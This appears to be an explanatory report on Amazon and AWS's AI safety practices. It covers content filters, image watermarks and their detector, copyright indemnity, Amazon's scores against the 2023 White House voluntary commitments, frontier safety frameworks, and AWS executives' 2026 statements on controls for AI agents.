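The invented rates are not especially pessimistic. Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten other moderation systems, but not Bedrock's, on 68 conversations that had gone wrong and on corrected versions of them. Azure's system caught 49% of the bad conversations with a false-alarm rate of 3%, while Lakera's caught 56% with a rate of 46%. General language models did better when the researchers gave them a list of hazards and the whole conversation. GPT-4o caught 90% with 8% false alarms, about the same as the strict setting. However, running a large model on every message costs more and takes longer.

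### Image watermarks

Filters act on content before it reaches a user, but people who later see a generated image online also need a way to find out where it came from. In November 2023, AWS announced the Titan Image Generator, which by default put an invisible watermark in every image it produced. AWS said it had designed the watermark to survive alterations.

People can't see the watermark, so they need a detector to find it. AWS made one generally available in the Bedrock console in April 2024 (AWS, 2024). A user uploads an image, and the detector reports whether it contains the watermark, along with a confidence level. It works on edited images and on images from customised versions of Titan.

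The detector checks only for Amazon's watermark, so a negative result rules out very little. If a newspaper checks a photograph of a flood and finds no watermark, the picture may be authentic, it may come from another company's generator, or someone may have damaged or removed the watermark.

Positive results also need careful interpretation. *Attack on AWS Bedrock's 'Titan'* (Wickens and Schulz, 2024) describes a weakness that outside researchers found in the watermark and that AWS has since fixed. AWS replied that since 13 September 2024 it had applied the watermark only to the areas of an image that Titan had modified, and that customers did not need to do anything. If someone used Titan to remove a parked car from a real photograph of the flood, a positive result would show that Titan had altered the picture, even though the flood was real.

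AWS continued the approach with its Nova models in December 2024. It watermarks images from Nova Canvas and videos from Nova Reel, according to AWS's *Advancing AI trust with new responsible AI tools, capabilities, and resources* (2024). Canvas also adds metadata by default using C2PA, a technical standard shared by many companies for attaching a record of a file's origin. Software from different companies can read this record but not Amazon's watermark. However, the record can be lost when someone takes a screenshot. Using both methods makes sense because they fail in different circumstances.

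AWS designed the Nova detector for people, so Hallinan warned that billions of agents would overwhelm it. According to the text on Zenn, he expected so much traffic because an agent that receives a picture needs to know where it came from for intellectual property reasons. The load could be even heavier than in his example if ten companies each had a detector for their own images, because an agent might have to check an unidentified picture with all ten. Those detectors still wouldn't identify pictures from generators that add no watermark.

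### Licences and lawsuits

AWS's early protections for intellectual property concerned code and copyright claims. Hallinan's July 2023 post mentioned a reference tracker in CodeWhisperer, a programming assistant. When CodeWhisperer suggested code that resembled an open-source project, the tracker could show the project's licence and a link to the original. The programmer then decided whether to use the code and how to credit it. The licence matters because some open-source licences require little more than a credit, while others can oblige a company to publish its own code.

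A tracker like this is most useful for recognisable copying. Code that a model reproduced from someone's program with new variable names, as in Kearns's example, would be harder to match. The programmer must still make the legal judgement, and may not know what a licence requires.

In November 2023, Hallinan and Philomin announced a copyright indemnity. If someone sued a customer for copyright infringement over the output of a listed service, AWS would defend the case and pay any judgment or settlement, provided the customer had used the service responsibly. AWS's standard indemnity separately covered claims about the services themselves and the data AWS had used to train them.

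The list had eight services:

- Titan Text Express and Titan Text Lite, which generate text
- Titan Embeddings and Titan Multimodal Embeddings, which turn content into lists of numbers
- CodeWhisperer Professional
- AWS HealthScribe, which drafts clinical notes
- Amazon Lex, for building chatbots
- Amazon Personalize, for recommendations

The list did not include the Titan Image Generator, which AWS announced in the same post. Perhaps this was because the generator was still in preview. The omission mattered because a picture in a famous artist's style seems much more likely to provoke a lawsuit than a list of numbers. All eight services were Amazon's own, so a bank that used another company's model through Bedrock was not protected.

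The 2023 list can't be relied on to show whether the indemnity covers newer models such as Nova Canvas. Hallinan and Philomin referred customers to section 50.10 of AWS's Service Terms, and a company that plans to rely on the indemnity should check the current version before publishing.

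## The White House commitments and what Amazon did about them

Amazon's image watermark also helped it keep a promise to the US government. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. Have staff and outside experts try to make their models misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests should cover weapons, cyberattacks, the use of other software, self-replication and bias.
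2. Share information about risks with each other and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, using watermarks or records of origin.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.
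7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Use advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first promise covers help with weapons, which Hallinan and Philomin left out of their 2023 posts.

Under a scope clause, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed Titan and OpenAI's GPT-4 among the models that marked this frontier. Five of the eight commitments (the first, third, fourth, fifth and sixth) refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope", and no model then on the market qualified. Amazon could have released a better Titan without taking on those duties, as long as it was no more powerful than GPT-4.

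Eight more companies signed in September 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the White House used each company's own most advanced model as the baseline for that round. Under that wording, the commitments would have covered a more advanced version of Amazon's Titan.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and attached no penalties.

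### Hallinan's posts and Philomin's interview

In July 2023, Hallinan gave the commitments as an example of cooperation, right after mentioning Amazon's work with NIST, the international standards body ISO, the Responsible AI Institute and the Partnership on AI. In the November post for AWS, he and Philomin wrote that the company had "encouraged and supported" the commitments and the UK's AI Safety Summit.

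They did not list the eight promises in either post or explain how AWS would keep them. This is a little surprising, because the November post announced the Titan watermark and new AI Service Cards, which relate directly to the fifth and sixth promises.

Philomin told The Verge, in an interview AIPressRoom reprinted, that the watermark was part of the commitments Amazon had signed at the White House, and that Amazon wanted a mark nobody could remove by cropping or compression. The fifth commitment also calls for a tool to identify a company's own output, and AWS later provided a detector that does this.

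The November post left the Titan Image Generator off its list of indemnified services, but Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS said the copyright indemnity would protect customers who used it, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients*.

### How researchers scored Amazon

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024 could show that they had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 363 (about 76%), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

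Amazon met 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7%, the same as Meta. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after Amazon, came last with 13.3%. Amazon scored above the overall mean of 53.3% but slightly below the mean of 69.0% for the seven original signatories. The second comparison is fairer because those companies made their promises on the same day.

| Commitment | Amazon's score | Average of all companies | What Amazon missed |
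|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 1 of 3 | 35% | External red-teaming; coverage of all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 53% | Sharing with government |
| Security of model weights | 1 of 3 | 23% | Programme to detect insider threats; limits on staff access |
| Reports from outsiders | 1 of 2 | 34% | Bounties, contests or prizes |
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 of 4 | 92% | Nothing |
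| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 64% | Results of adversarial testing |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | 35% | Support for research; helping citizens understand AI |

Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarks, so Amazon's score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers gave companies credit for any medium their models didn't produce, and Amazon got the audio point this way because Nova didn't produce audio. It earned the other three points for watermarking Nova's images and videos, offering a detector and helping to run the group behind the C2PA standard.

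On red-teaming, the researchers found no evidence that Amazon had tested whether its models could copy themselves or what happened when they used other software. They also did not count Amazon's work on drug development and energy use as helping with society's greatest challenges, because Amazon was selling those services commercially.

Amazon and the researchers differed over what counts as information sharing. A year after signing, Amazon called information sharing between companies and governments crucial, and pointed to a consortium set up by NIST. Wang and colleagues gave every company in that consortium a point for joining a forum. But they also wanted evidence that companies shared non-public information with the government, and found it only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

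### Zeros that may be too harsh

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so it doesn't prove that Amazon did nothing. Except under the sixth commitment, the companies had not promised to publish anything about their compliance, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret.

Wang and colleagues cite only an Amazon blog post, *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024), for seven of Amazon's 20 points. If Amazon had done the same work without writing about it, it might have scored 13.

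Two of the zeros are questionable even on the public evidence. Under the fourth commitment, companies could either offer bounties or prizes, or include AI in an existing bug bounty programme. The researchers found that Amazon had done the second, but they scored the two options separately, so Amazon got half marks for a commitment it had arguably kept in full.

The researchers also found "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming, yet noted under another indicator that Amazon reported using it. Amazon's statement for the UK summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had already mentioned outside red-teaming vendors. Changing both zeros would bring Amazon to 22 points, or 73.3%, although changing the bounty rule would also raise Google's and Meta's scores.

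In the same statement, Amazon described monitoring for insider threats and a security team that included former law enforcement personnel. The score of zero for insider threats is easier to defend, because the researchers wanted evidence about Nova, which came out a year after the statement.

The points need to be read as cautiously as the zeros. Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting a minimum standard, and a point doesn't show that a company acted because of its promise. For example, AWS launched its AI Service Cards in 2022, before the commitments existed. Nobody created a body to monitor compliance, so there was no official with access to Amazon's records who could resolve these doubts.

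### The UK summit and Amazon's safety framework

Before the November 2023 summit, the UK government asked AI companies when they would consider it unsafe to continue developing or deploying a model. Amazon named no such conditions in its statement. It said that it compared Titan with a baseline, such as what a malicious person could do with internet access alone, and that its models posed no added safety risk. It also argued that measuring capabilities was an evolving science.

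Amazon did not name the statement's author. The statement includes the same six concerns as Hallinan's July post, and a point he made again in 2025, that a test result depends on both the model and the dataset.

Amazon set more definite rules for its customers. AWS's Responsible AI Policy barred them from using its AI for intentional disinformation or to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. AWS could suspend customers who continued to break its rules, but the voluntary commitments gave the White House no similar power over AWS.

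In 2024 AWS obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. This gave customers some outside assurance about AWS's processes. But the standard concerns management, so a certificate doesn't show how often a particular model gives a harmful answer.

Amazon was also one of 16 companies that signed further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It followed these with a frontier safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The framework has thresholds for three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

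*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Only Anthropic, G42, Cohere and Microsoft earned any credit for having a senior executive responsible for risk, so Amazon got none.

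The researchers also criticised most companies' frameworks for using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions like pausing development. An outsider can hardly show that a company has broken a promise to consider something.

The scoring standard was demanding, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had also helped write the risk management framework behind it. The team accepted that low scores might be natural in such a young field. However, a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's youth can't fully explain a median of 18%.

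Frameworks like these are becoming less voluntary. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. This makes their promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that commits to a precise threshold is easier to fine than one that commits to "appropriate" safeguards.

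### Amazon's statements in 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, but Amazon declined to join them. A spokesperson said the company did not see "a choice between progress and safety", according to Deccan Chronicle. Amazon wanted developers to release models only when they were safe and fully tested, and expected the industry to work with government on suitable protections.

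Amazon has a financial interest on several sides of this debate because it both competes and does business with other developers. 李 (2026), in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*, reports that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, whose chief executive began the call for a slowdown. Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

Garman, the AWS chief executive, wrote in a blog post on 23 November that "trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions", and that companies should engineer systems whose outcomes they control regardless of what runs inside them. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI safety*, reports that Garman compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which is a last resort rather than a driver's main protection. Garman also wanted developers to stress-test their controls and monitor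 their models continuously. He warned that "hype" about safety could distract leaders from building better software. According to the headline of Moore (2026), *'Get the foundation right'*, he also urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

Garman proposed that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. This sensibly limits the damage one agent can do to its owner's files or bank account. It would not help the beach restaurant in Hallinan's example, because all 300 travellers are allowed to call it, so their agents would be too.

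About a week later, at re:Invent, Garman argued that small error rates matter because an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would have only about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The exact figure is nearer 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000), if the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the task. The calculation is a good argument for controls outside the model, but it was also a sales pitch, because AWS launched Greenlight the same week.

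### The case for and against voluntary promises

Garman's car comparison leaves out the role of law. Carmakers engineer their brakes, but governments set standards for them and can order a recall, so drivers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's good intentions or engineering reports.

Speed is the main argument for voluntary commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that they offered some accountability during the time it would take to make binding rules (DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023)). Companies can also try different methods and use the same methods in several countries. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble. Nobody withdrew the commitments, whereas President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded.

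James Steyer, who runs the ratings organisation Common Sense Media, welcomed the White House's efforts but said that many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges, according to The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023). A company that breaks such a pledge faces no penalty and may still enjoy the good publicity from making it. Vague wording makes the problem worse, as when the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what would count as success.

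Amazon's record supports parts of both arguments. It announced a watermark within months, without waiting for a law. But a watermark is also a feature AWS could advertise to customers, and outsiders could check that the detector worked. Amazon did worse on promises that were harder for outsiders to check, such as the security of model weights, where the researchers could not tell whether its practices were poor or just undisclosed.

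Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done about each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its actions to its promises. Amazon could publish a similar page without giving up much flexibility. For security measures it can't safely publish, it would also need to let an independent auditor inspect the evidence and publish a conclusion.
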